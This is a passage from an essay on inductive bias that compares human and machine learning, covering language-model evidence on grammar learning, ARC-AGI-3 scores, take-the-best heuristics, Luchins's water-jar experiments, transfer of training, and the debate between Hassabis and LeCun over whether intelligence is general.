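The argument so far follows premises 1 to 3 and shows that children have a bias by about age three. Chomsky's further conclusion, that the bias is innate and specific to language, needs more support. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz replied in 2002 that revealing sentences may not be as rare as linguists had assumed. Children might also learn from indirect evidence. In 2011 Amy Perfors and colleagues gave a Bayesian learner real speech to children, and it favoured a grammar with nested phrases over one that treats sentences as strings, though it started with no preference for nesting. The learner did have both kinds of grammar available and a prior that favoured shorter grammars.

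Language models have revived this debate. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two experiments on forming questions. In the first, neural networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. A later experiment used the same data but a more realistic training goal, and the networks learned the rule based on sentence structure instead. A network's training goal is therefore another source of inductive bias.

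Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models undermine the view that the biases needed to learn language must be specific to language and must rule out some grammars completely. They do not think the models refute innate biases in general. A network's biases are mostly *soft*, meaning that they make some grammars less likely without excluding them. One bias favors patterns in which related words are close together. Another favors functions whose output seldom changes when one small part of the input does, which suits language but makes problems like parity hard.

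Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz doubt that the contrast between soft and hard biases makes sense, because every learner has a fixed set of computable hypotheses and so has a hard limit. Futrell and Mahowald accept that this limit exists but reply that it explains little, because a large network can represent a vast range of functions and what it learns in practice depends mainly on its soft biases toward some of them over others. This seems right, and it matches the distinction between a hypothesis class, which is the set of functions a learner can represent, and a prior, which gives some of them more weight than others.

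Other critics argue that a model can't tell us much about people if it also learns "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. One such language marks a verb by placing a word exactly four words after it. In a 2024 study by Julie Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and others, every impossible version of English they tested was harder for a language model to learn than English itself. Futrell and Mahowald take this as evidence that the model's biases fit human language, though not perfectly. They add that people may not be so different from models, since volunteers in one experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

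The amount of data is a more serious difference. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on a human-sized amount of text are much less impressive, which Griffiths and colleagues regard as evidence that the models lack biases like ours. The success of large models therefore shows that a learner with enough text can acquire grammar without a built-in one, but not that a child could do so from the speech that children hear.

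Griffiths and colleagues also point out that a network can acquire better biases through training. A model that has learned from a large body of text can often pick up a new task from a few examples, which a network starting from scratch cannot. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, study a more direct method called meta-learning. The network is trained on many related tasks, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the network's starting parameters so that it will learn the next task faster. It can then learn a new task of the same kind in a few steps, sometimes just one, where an ordinary network may need hundreds or thousands. The two networks differ only in their starting parameters, so those must contain the bias.

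An observer who saw only the final stage of training might call this bias innate. That is correct if the learner is the network that faces the new task, but not if it is the whole training process, which includes the earlier tasks. Likewise, a bias present at birth is innate to the child but not to the evolutionary history that produced the child. In both cases the earlier stage also needed a bias, and the starting point it produced helps only with tasks that resemble the earlier ones.

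### Games that assume core knowledge

Chollet's puzzles have developed into a series of tests for comparing AI systems with people. The latest, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The designers tried to rely only on core knowledge: basic ideas of geometry and physics, and the expectation that objects persist and can collide and that some of them pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

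The score compares how many actions a player needs with how many people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the organizers did not select for puzzle skill. People can solve all the games. The best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026, but their scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the best result as of July, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest one.

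| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models at the time | Below 1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes between turns | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, also keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with a similar special setup | 100% |

When it could keep its earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. People therefore no longer have the advantage of needing less experience to learn these games.

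The human results show that adults share whatever expectations the games require, but not whether those expectations are early or innate, because the designers assumed core knowledge and did not test for it. The models' results show that a learner can acquire suitable expectations without a human childhood. It may still need human help, since the models learned from enormous amounts of text written by people, much of it shaped by their expectations about objects and goals.

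The 100% figure for people also reflects how the designers chose the games. They tested each one on human players and kept it only if the players did well enough. A game like the one with the princess, in which the rewards lay where nobody thought to look, would probably have failed that test.

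## Stored procedures in human decisions

People also reuse methods from earlier problems. A commuter who once worked out the fastest way to the station takes the same streets the next day without looking at a map. The method includes no explicit assumption about traffic, but it works only if the roads are much as they were. Anyone who reuses a method treats the new case as similar to the old ones in the ways that matter. This is an inductive bias in the sense of premise 3, and it is implicit and learned.

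### Why people reuse methods

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human thought to three limits:

- Time. A lifetime provides less than a million hours of experience, and people must learn some things, such as how to recognize a tiger, from very few examples.
- Computation. Each person has one brain, with a fixed capacity, for every problem they face.
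- Communication. People can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they have to teach, talk and write.

These limits all apply differently to machines, because engineers can add data and processors and copy what one machine has learned to another. People have to economize, and one way is to break a problem into parts and reuse solutions to parts they have met before.

Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. With an enormous table of solutions, a computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need about 50. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences of moves and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Their solutions are longer, but the method fits in a booklet, so one person can teach it to another.

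Reusing a method can save time even if the method sometimes fails. Suppose a commuter needs ten minutes to work out a route and one minute to remember an old one, and a wrong route adds 30 minutes to the journey. If the old route fails with probability *p*, reusing it adds 1 + 30*p* minutes on average, which is less than ten if *p* is below 30%. The commuter has to estimate *p* from past journeys, so deciding to reuse the route is itself an induction.

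### Keeping the results of earlier reasoning

In computer science, *amortized inference* means reusing the results of past reasoning to help answer later questions, which spreads the original effort over many uses. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) illustrates this with a blotchy picture that most people can't make out at first. Once they have found the dalmatian in it, they recognize it immediately every time.

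They tested whether people also reuse answers about probabilities. Participants saw a chart of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general had a 50% chance of defecting. Every other officer had a 70% chance if their superior defected and a 30% chance if their superior stayed loyal.

Suppose both of a colonel's captains have defected. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the colonel has defected too is 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. Someone who then has to judge the general can reuse this answer:

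0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 64%.

A person who estimated the colonel's probability at only 60% would get 54% for the general. Reusing the first answer therefore carries any mistake in it over to the second. Gershman and Goodman looked for this effect.

In the first experiment, 146 people answered six questions. Half of them answered an easier question, like the one about the colonel, before a harder one that depended on it. The other half answered these two in the opposite order. When the easier question came first, people's answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.28. In the opposite order, there was no significant correlation. Answers to the easier question also didn't predict answers to a question with the same structure about different officers, so the result is not just due to some people preferring high numbers. In a second experiment, with 134 people, those who saw the easier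 question first also answered the harder one relatively quickly.

This is reasonable evidence that people reuse intermediate answers, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation between people.

Stored answers are most useful when conditions don't change. *Hybrid predictive coding* describes how they can replace more demanding reasoning in a statistically stable environment. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* predicts that slower reasoning will help more in novel or ambiguous cases.

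Storage can also change what a learner finds simple. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, a simulated learner adds concepts that have worked to a library and then builds with them as if they were basic. Combinations that once took many steps to build now take few, so the learner is more likely to consider them. Storing a concept therefore has the same effect as giving it a shorter codeword, or equivalently a higher prior.

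### Bias, variance and noise

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that heuristics can be more accurate than complex methods, even when information and computation are unlimited. Heuristics are usually defended as a way to save effort with some loss of accuracy.

Their argument divides a method's expected squared error into three parts:

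total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias here means statistical bias, a method's average error. Variance is the spread of its predictions across samples, and noise is variation in the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose the true average temperature on 1 May is 15 degrees, and two forecasters each make one prediction from each of three samples of past weather. The first predicts 12, 13 and 14. These average 13, so the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 0.7. The second predicts 10, 15 and 20, which gives no bias but a variance of 16.7. Noise adds the same amount to both forecasters' total error, because the temperature on a particular 1 May will differ from the average. The biased forecaster still has a much smaller total error.

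Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures for the year 2000. They fitted polynomials, curves that become more flexible as their degree rises, to samples of 30 days. Higher degrees always fitted the sampled days better, but a degree-4 curve predicted new observations best. They then invented a place where the true pattern was a degree-3 curve. A degree-2 curve predicted better there than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true pattern, because the more flexible curve also fitted random variation in the sample.

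A method that can fit many patterns has low bias but tends to have high variance when data are scarce. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a mind may do better with a toolbox of specialized heuristics than with one flexible, general method. They accept that each heuristic has its own domain, since "all inductive processes, including heuristics, make bets."

### Take-the-best

Their main example is *take-the-best*, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. It uses yes-or-no clues, called cues:

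1. Go through the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is how often it gives the right answer when it differs between the two things.
2. Stop at the first cue that differs.
3. Choose the thing that this cue favours, and ignore the remaining cues.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies the rule to homelessness in American cities. This excerpt from its data lists cues in order of validity, and "yes" suggests more homelessness.

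| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | yes | no | yes | no |
| Low vacancy rate | yes | yes | yes | no |
| High temperature | yes | no | yes | yes |
| High unemployment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| High poverty | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Little public housing | yes | yes | no | no |

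To compare Chicago with New Orleans, we start with rent control, which neither city has. The vacancy rate differs, so we stop there and correctly choose Chicago. Los Angeles and New York have the same values for the first five cues, so we need the sixth, which correctly favours Los Angeles. For Chicago and New York we stop at rent control and choose New York, which is wrong. The rule gets the other three pairs right, for a total of five out of six.

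*Tallying*, an even simpler method, counts each city's "yes" cues. It gives New York five and Chicago four, so it makes the same mistake.

*Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) reports a comparison of heuristics with other methods on 20 data sets, ranging from house prices to school drop-out rates. The main alternative was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for every cue and adds up the weighted cues.

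| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the data used for training | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order, stopping at the first that differs | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression best fitted the data it had already seen, but take-the-best predicted new data better. However, Collins points out in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics* that the contest favoured take-the-best in two ways. Only two of the data sets had more than 100 examples, and regression received yes-or-no cues even where the original data were numbers. With the full numbers, regression and take-the-best tied at 76% on new data. A more elaborate Bayesian method, which took days of computing, beat take-the-best by up to three percentage points.

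Şimşek and Buckmann later ran a larger test, on 63 data sets, in *Learning From Small Samples*. After training on half of the objects in each set, logistic regression (a version of regression for yes-or-no outcomes) was right 74.7% of the time, take-the-best 74.3% and tallying 72.5%. Take-the-best no longer had a lead over regression. It is still surprising that it came within half a percentage point, since it ignores so much of the information that regression uses.

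Şimşek and Buckmann also explain why such simple rules are quick to learn. Suppose a cue points the right way 80% of the time, but we don't know which way that is. After one informative example we have an 80% chance of guessing the direction correctly, so our chance of getting the next case right is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

After three examples it is 74%, and it can never exceed 80%. Tallying, which only has to learn the directions of the cues, did best when there were very few training examples.

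### Where the rule wins and loses

Take-the-best works well when no combination of later cues should outweigh an earlier one. Suppose the correct weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A city with only the first cue scores 8, and a city with only the other three scores 7. Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so adding up the weights always gives the same answer as stopping at the first difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues call such weights non-compensatory and found them in four of the 20 data sets. If the weights were instead 4, 3, 3 and 2, the last three cues together could outweigh the first, and take-the-best would sometimes choose the city with the lower score.

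Whether take-the-best or tallying works better also depends on the number of cues. Three yes-or-no cues can distinguish at most eight cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues show that when cues are this scarce, take-the-best beats tallying in most environments with fewer than 1,000 objects. Tallying does better when cues are abundant, because later cues can offset errors from earlier ones.

How well a strategy predicts depends on the structure of the environment and on how well a learner can estimate the order of the cues from limited data. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a more careful version that re-ranks the remaining cues after each step, using only the cases that are still undecided. Take-the-best predicted better in an artificial environment where all the cues were as closely related to the answer as possible. The more careful version predicted better in one where the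 cues were unrelated to each other and had non-compensatory weights, although this structure seems ideal for take-the-best.

In both environments, take-the-best had no statistical bias, and almost all the difference between the methods came from variance. The claim in the paper's subtitle that "biased minds make better inferences" is therefore true of take-the-best in these tests only if "biased" means having an inductive bias. The rule ignores relationships between cues, which makes it less sensitive to chance patterns in a small or noisy sample. Ignoring those relationships can be a mistake when there is more data, or when they are stronger and affect the answer.

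### Whether people use such rules

A rule can predict well even if people don't follow it. Ben Newell and colleagues reported in 2003 that only a third of their participants behaved fully consistently with the three steps of take-the-best. In another experiment, only three of 16 people looked up cues in order of validity.

Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the first result depends on a strict threshold, because Newell's team counted only people who followed the rule at least 90% of the time. On average, participants in that experiment followed the three steps in 75%, 80% and 89% of cases. They also say that the right test is whether another model predicts people's choices better. They cite work by Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky in which take-the-best fitted most participants better than a method that weighs and adds all the cues.

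Gigerenzer and Brighton's reply to the second result is less reassuring. The four cues had validities of 80%, 75%, 70% and 69%, and participants had 60 trials to learn them. Gigerenzer and Brighton calculate that even someone with perfect memory would need at least 100 trials to rank the last two. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but people outside a laboratory rarely get 100 trials with clear feedback either, so they may often not know the order the rule requires. Confusing two cues this similar would reduce accuracy only slightly, which supports the claim that the rule is useful more than the claim that people follow it exactly.

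There is better evidence that people change methods in response to feedback. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time for one group, and a method that weighed all the cues did so for the other. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

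A person who can switch between heuristics can handle a wider range of problems than any one heuristic can, but the toolbox as a whole is still biased toward some problems, as is any learner that shifts its bias.

### The water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known demonstration that people keep using a stored method after it stops being useful. In his problems, people use three unmarked jars, A, B and C, to measure out a given amount of water from a plentiful supply. These examples come from *Mind the Trap*, a mindfulness study that adapted his design.

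| Type of problem | Sizes of A, B and C | Goal | Long method: B − A − 2C | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | does not work |
| Either method works | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 6 = 18 | A + C = 18 |
| Only the short method works | 14, 39, 8 | 6 | 39 − 14 − 16 = 9 | A − C = 6 |

To solve the practice problem, we fill B with 127 units, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, leaving 100 units in B. After several such problems, many people use this long method wherever it works. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, reports that in one of Luchins's groups of college freshmen, 77% of solutions to the first two problems that could be solved by the long method or a shorter one used the long method.

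Luchins believed that the amount of practice made no difference beyond the first problem. *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested this with 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it | Failed the problem that required it |
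|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 22% | 11% |
| 5 | 27% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 12% | 25% |
| 40 | 7% | 57% |

Each group had only about 14 students, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall trend is clear. Practice also made students faster. Those who solved 40 practice problems took 18 seconds on the last one, compared with 32 seconds for those who solved only one. Tiredness might explain some of the failures after 40 problems, but it is unlikely to explain them all, because students in that group solved 98% of their practice problems correctly.

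Shulman raised a good objection to calling the long method a mistake when both methods work. Someone who already knows the long method can finish in a few seconds, and looking for a shortcut might take longer. Reusing the long method would then be sensible. This objection doesn't apply to the problem that only the short method solves, where the long method leaves 9 units instead of the required 6.

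The effect is hard to prevent. An abstract by Luchins and Edith Luchins, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces, describes most attempts to prevent or weaken it as quite ineffective. According to Shulman, even using real jars and liquid did little to reduce it. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* discusses eye-tracking evidence that people who fail to switch methods keep looking at the parts of the problem that the old method uses.

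People behave similarly with more practical methods. Bayesian problems are usually easier when the information is given as natural frequencies, such as "8 out of 10". *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* reports that many people given natural frequencies converted them back into probabilities, the format they knew, and lost the advantage.

### Chess positions

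Experts' memory also depends on stored patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three did poorly and the master's advantage disappeared.

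Chase and Simon concluded that the master had learned many groups of pieces, or *chunks*, and could remember each as a unit, but had no better general memory than the weaker players. Their experiment had only one player at each level, which is too few to detect a small difference. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon combined results from several studies and found that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better, though their advantage is much larger for positions from real games. This fits the original explanation, because random positions sometimes contain familiar groups by chance, and someone who has stored more groups should find more of them.

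### Whether training transfers

If practice strengthened a general ability, people who trained on one task should improve at very different ones. Psychologists call this *far transfer*, and they call improvement on closely related tasks *near transfer*. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give the example of studying algebra, which might help with geometry (near) or with learning Chinese (far).

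One analysis combined 14 meta-analyses of training in memory exercises, video games, music and chess, with 21,968 participants in total. Before any corrections, the average far-transfer effect was *g* = 0.12, meaning that trained people scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than untrained ones, or a little under two points on an IQ scale. After correcting for the tendency to publish positive results and counting only studies whose control group did some other demanding activity, the far-transfer effect fell to 0.00, but near transfer remained.

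Some researchers disagree. Jacky Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active control groups and groups that did nothing, which would remove one reason for preferring the lower figure. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer. In 2019, 48 researchers led by Shawn Green objected to treating different kinds of training as one category. Gobet and Sala answer that the far-transfer results vary no more between kinds of training than they would by chance. This answer is good for memory training, which has many studies, but weaker for chess, where only three samples had an active control group.

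*Training Willpower* reports more mixed results. Of the 16 meta-analyses it covers, ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. But it defines far transfer broadly enough to include improvement on laboratory tests of other mental skills. The number of positive reviews also doesn't show how large the effect is or whether it would survive better controls. In sport, *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches the same negative conclusion as Gobet and Sala.

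Even near transfer is uncertain for some groups. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* combined six trials with 376 people who had mild cognitive impairment. The average immediate effect on related tasks was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.50, so there could be a moderate benefit or none.

The evidence therefore favours Gobet and Sala on the kinds of training that researchers have tested most. It suggests that practising a task mainly teaches people methods for that task and closely related ones. But this does not show that people are bounded learners. Someone whose Chinese doesn't improve when they study algebra can still learn Chinese by studying Chinese. Even a learner with no limits might gain nothing from algebra that helped with Chinese, if the two had nothing useful in common.

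Transfer may also be narrow because most programmes repeat a few kinds of task, which gives people little reason to develop a method that works more widely. Tenenbaum and McCoy describe networks that learn new tasks quickly after training on many related ones. More varied practice might therefore help people too, though probably only with tasks that resemble the ones they practised.

The water-jar experiment is more direct evidence of a bound. After 40 practice problems, most students failed a problem that nearly all unpractised students solved. The practised students failed because they used a method that had given the right answer 40 times in a row.

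## Whether universal computation makes human intelligence general

Most students who fail a water-jar problem out of habit could solve it after a hint, and with enough paper and patience they could carry out any written procedure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a similar point to argue that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that it is highly specialized. They disagree partly about people and partly about what "general" means.

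### Four meanings of "general"

Applied to a mind or a machine, "general" can mean any of these:

- *Unbeatable*: no other learner does better at any task.
- *Universal as a computer*: it can run any program, given enough time and memory.
- *Able to learn anything eventually*: it would learn any task that a computer could do, given unlimited time, memory and data.
- *Broad*: it can learn a wide range of the tasks that this world presents, at a cost it can afford.

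A new laptop with an empty disk is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it isn't a learner. If someone showed it a million labelled blocks, it still would not label the next one without a learning program. A system can also learn a fairly broad range of tasks without being universal. An image network that performs the same number of steps for every picture can't run a program that needs more steps, but engineers can train it to recognize animals, tumours or handwriting.

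Learning something eventually is also very different from learning it in a feasible amount of time. Suppose a learner tries every program in order of length until one fits its data. If the right program is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ programs of that length, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter similarly say that succeeding in the very long run may take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work.

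### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is specialized and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

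Hassabis granted the no-free-lunch point: any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that in theory the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that human brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.)

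LeCun also appeals to the theorems. LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) says they show that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This is right if it means a small share of all possible tasks. Suppose a learner has to label 100 unseen cases "yes" or "no". By the same count as for the breakfast histories, the learner gets at least 90 right in only about one in 65 quadrillion possible labellings.

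But that share is the same for every learner, so it can't show that people are more specialized than other learners. Nearly all of the other labellings also have no pattern that a short description could capture. LeCun himself says that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. A learner that fails on random labellings could still handle most of the tasks anyone cares about.

### From running programs to learning

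Universal computation doesn't determine what a system will learn. A learner that favours straight lines and one that favours cubics can run on the same laptop. So can a procedure that chooses the model with the best cross-validation score and one that chooses the model with the worst. If brains are universal computers, they could in principle run any of these procedures, but what people learn depends on which ones their brains actually run.

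Hassabis's claim is stronger, because it is about learning anything computable. Putnam's argument rules out the most ambitious reading of that claim, even for a learner with unlimited time and data. If a brain is a kind of Turing machine, the argument applies to it too.

Some weaker claims are true. A learner that searches through programs can eventually predict every sequence that a computer can produce within a fixed time limit, such as a million steps per bit, if the learner is allowed more time than that. It can also master any task with finitely many cases by memorizing them all, but then it doesn't generalize to cases it hasn't seen.

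Hassabis may instead have meant that a suitable education exists for every computable task. This is true of a universal computer if the education can include the text of a program, and people can follow instructions for things they would never have worked out themselves. But in that case the person who wrote the instructions chose the pattern, and the follower needed only the ability to carry them out.

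In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say it is far from obvious that brains can run any program even approximately. Their main reply is that even if brains could, it wouldn't matter, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply to an argument that relies on unlimited resources. Their doubt about brains seems less important, because Alan Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and a patient person with enough paper can do what the machine does.

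### What losing at chess shows

Goldfeder and colleagues' best-known example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, but who loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. LeCun makes the same point to Manyika by citing a $30 gadget that beats people at chess.

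A defeat like this could mean that people can't learn what good play requires, or that they can learn it but can't calculate fast enough. LeCun gave the second explanation on the podcast, saying that people are too slow at exploring the tree of possible moves and don't have enough memory for it.

Suppose a program examines ten million positions before choosing a move. A person following the same program by hand, working eight hours a day and spending a minute on each position, would choose the same move, but it would take about 57 years. People wrote the program and can understand its method.

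A fairer test of learning would remove the machine's search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to choose chess moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, about grandmaster level. So a machine can learn to judge positions very well, but much of its usual margin over grandmasters seems to come from search. The network also learned from about 15 billion examples scored by a strong chess program. People learn chess from far less experience, since seeing that many examples at one per second for 16 hours a day would take about 700 years.

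Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly answer that limited speed and memory are part of the human mind. If "broad" means able to learn with a feasible amount of time and memory, these limits do make human intelligence less broad. But they are not inductive biases, because a faster brain with the same expectations would overcome them. The video game with the princess is better evidence of a bias, because its players had time to look for rewards elsewhere.

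Hassabis answered the chess example by saying it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chess is weak evidence that human intelligence is general, because people invented a game that suited them and would probably have abandoned one that nobody could learn. Science and aircraft are better evidence, because nobody chose the laws of aerodynamics to suit the human mind.

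### Whether specialists must win

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable. They restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spends a finite amount of energy on a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero.

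The energy argument is different from the theorem, which ignores the energy needed for computing and would hold even if energy were unlimited. The energy argument assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose 100 tasks each take ten hours to learn, but eight of those hours are spent on skills that all the tasks share, such as reading. Someone could learn all 100 in 208 hours instead of 1,000. A specialist who spent all 208 hours on one task would probably still be better at it, but breadth takes much less effort than the energy argument suggests.

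Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but they add that it can hurt when the tasks compete for a network's capacity or pull its training in different directions. Their slogan is that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for different AIs.

They still want systems that can learn more than one thing. They propose aiming for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Broad training doesn't seem to prevent fast learning, since GPT-6 Astra picked up the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly after learning from an enormous range of text.

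### Measuring generality

Legg and Hutter reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version adds up an agent's results in every computable environment:

universal intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−*K*) × (the agent's expected total reward in that environment).

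Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count more, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains. Total reward has an upper limit, which keeps the sum finite.

This measure can rank a narrow agent above a broader one. Suppose there were only three environments, with *K* equal to 1, 2 and 3, and rewards ran from 0 to 1. An agent that earned full reward in the simplest environment and none in the others would score 0.5, while one that did the reverse would score 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. On another universal computer the order of the three lengths might be reversed, and the scores would then be 0.125 and 0.75. The measure therefore depends on the choice of machine, as Solomonoff induction does.

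AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest score. It combines Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing actions. The score is a weighted total across environments, so an agent designed for one environment can still do better there while AIXI is learning. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the measure's main drawback is that it is only a theoretical definition and nobody can use it directly to evaluate real agents.

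Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no finite system could have strong abilities in all computable environments. That is a good reason not to aim for the maximum score, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches its maximum. An agent can still score well by succeeding in the simpler environments, which receive most of the weight in the score.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge (priors) or training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has already encountered. Two systems that play a game equally well could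 differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a million games to learn it and the other needed far fewer.

Chollet also distinguishes *system-centric* generalization, to situations new to the system, from *developer-aware* generalization, to situations new to the developer as well. A program might show only the first kind, because its developer foresaw the cases that were new to it and wrote rules for them. In Chollet's view people show both, since they handle situations that no earlier humans faced as the species evolved. Handling such situations is a better test of human breadth than success at tasks that natural selection prepared us for.

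He uses "generality" only for the ability to handle new tasks across the whole range of human experience, and says this ability is general only "in a limited sense". He uses *universality* for the wider ability to handle any task that a system could practically tackle in our universe. He does not think universality is a reasonable goal for AI, but he points out that even it covers less than the no-free-lunch theorems, which apply to "any task at all".

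He also links generality to the *g factor*, a statistical factor that psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The g factor is weak evidence about how broad human intelligence is, because it describes differences between people on tests that people designed. If everyone were identical, there would be no such differences and so no g factor, but each person could still learn as much as they do now.

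### Richards and Byrnes

Goldfeder and colleagues regard "general in a limited sense" as a contradiction in terms. Steven Byrnes had already answered a similar complaint in *Response to Blake Richards*. He uses "general" in a sense that allows exceptions, as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", not as in "a general proof". He cares less about the word than about having some name for systems that can work out how to do new things.

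Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, said in an interview that a system good at literally everything is mathematically impossible. The theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do, and he accepted that a system could be as general as a person, or perhaps more so. But he doubted that any single system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit.

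Byrnes replied that this sounds much less impossible if the system only has to *build* something for each job. He imagined giving the mathematician John von Neumann 30 years, the relevant scientific literature, plenty of computing power and money to hire people, and asked whether von Neumann could build a program that predicts how proteins fold, a robot traffic guard, or a factory for new materials. Byrnes's answer each time was "maybe". Working out what kind of system would do a job, and then building it, takes similar skills in each case, even though folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common.

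This is a good reply to the idea that a jack of all trades must be mediocre at everything. It is also compatible with Goldfeder and colleagues' slogan, since one designer could build separate machines for proteins and laundry. But it is a thought experiment about an exceptional person with a large staff, and premise 4 still applies. Von Neumann would have to find regularities and build on earlier discoveries, so his approach would fail in a world where past experiments were no guide to new ones.

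### General over which tasks

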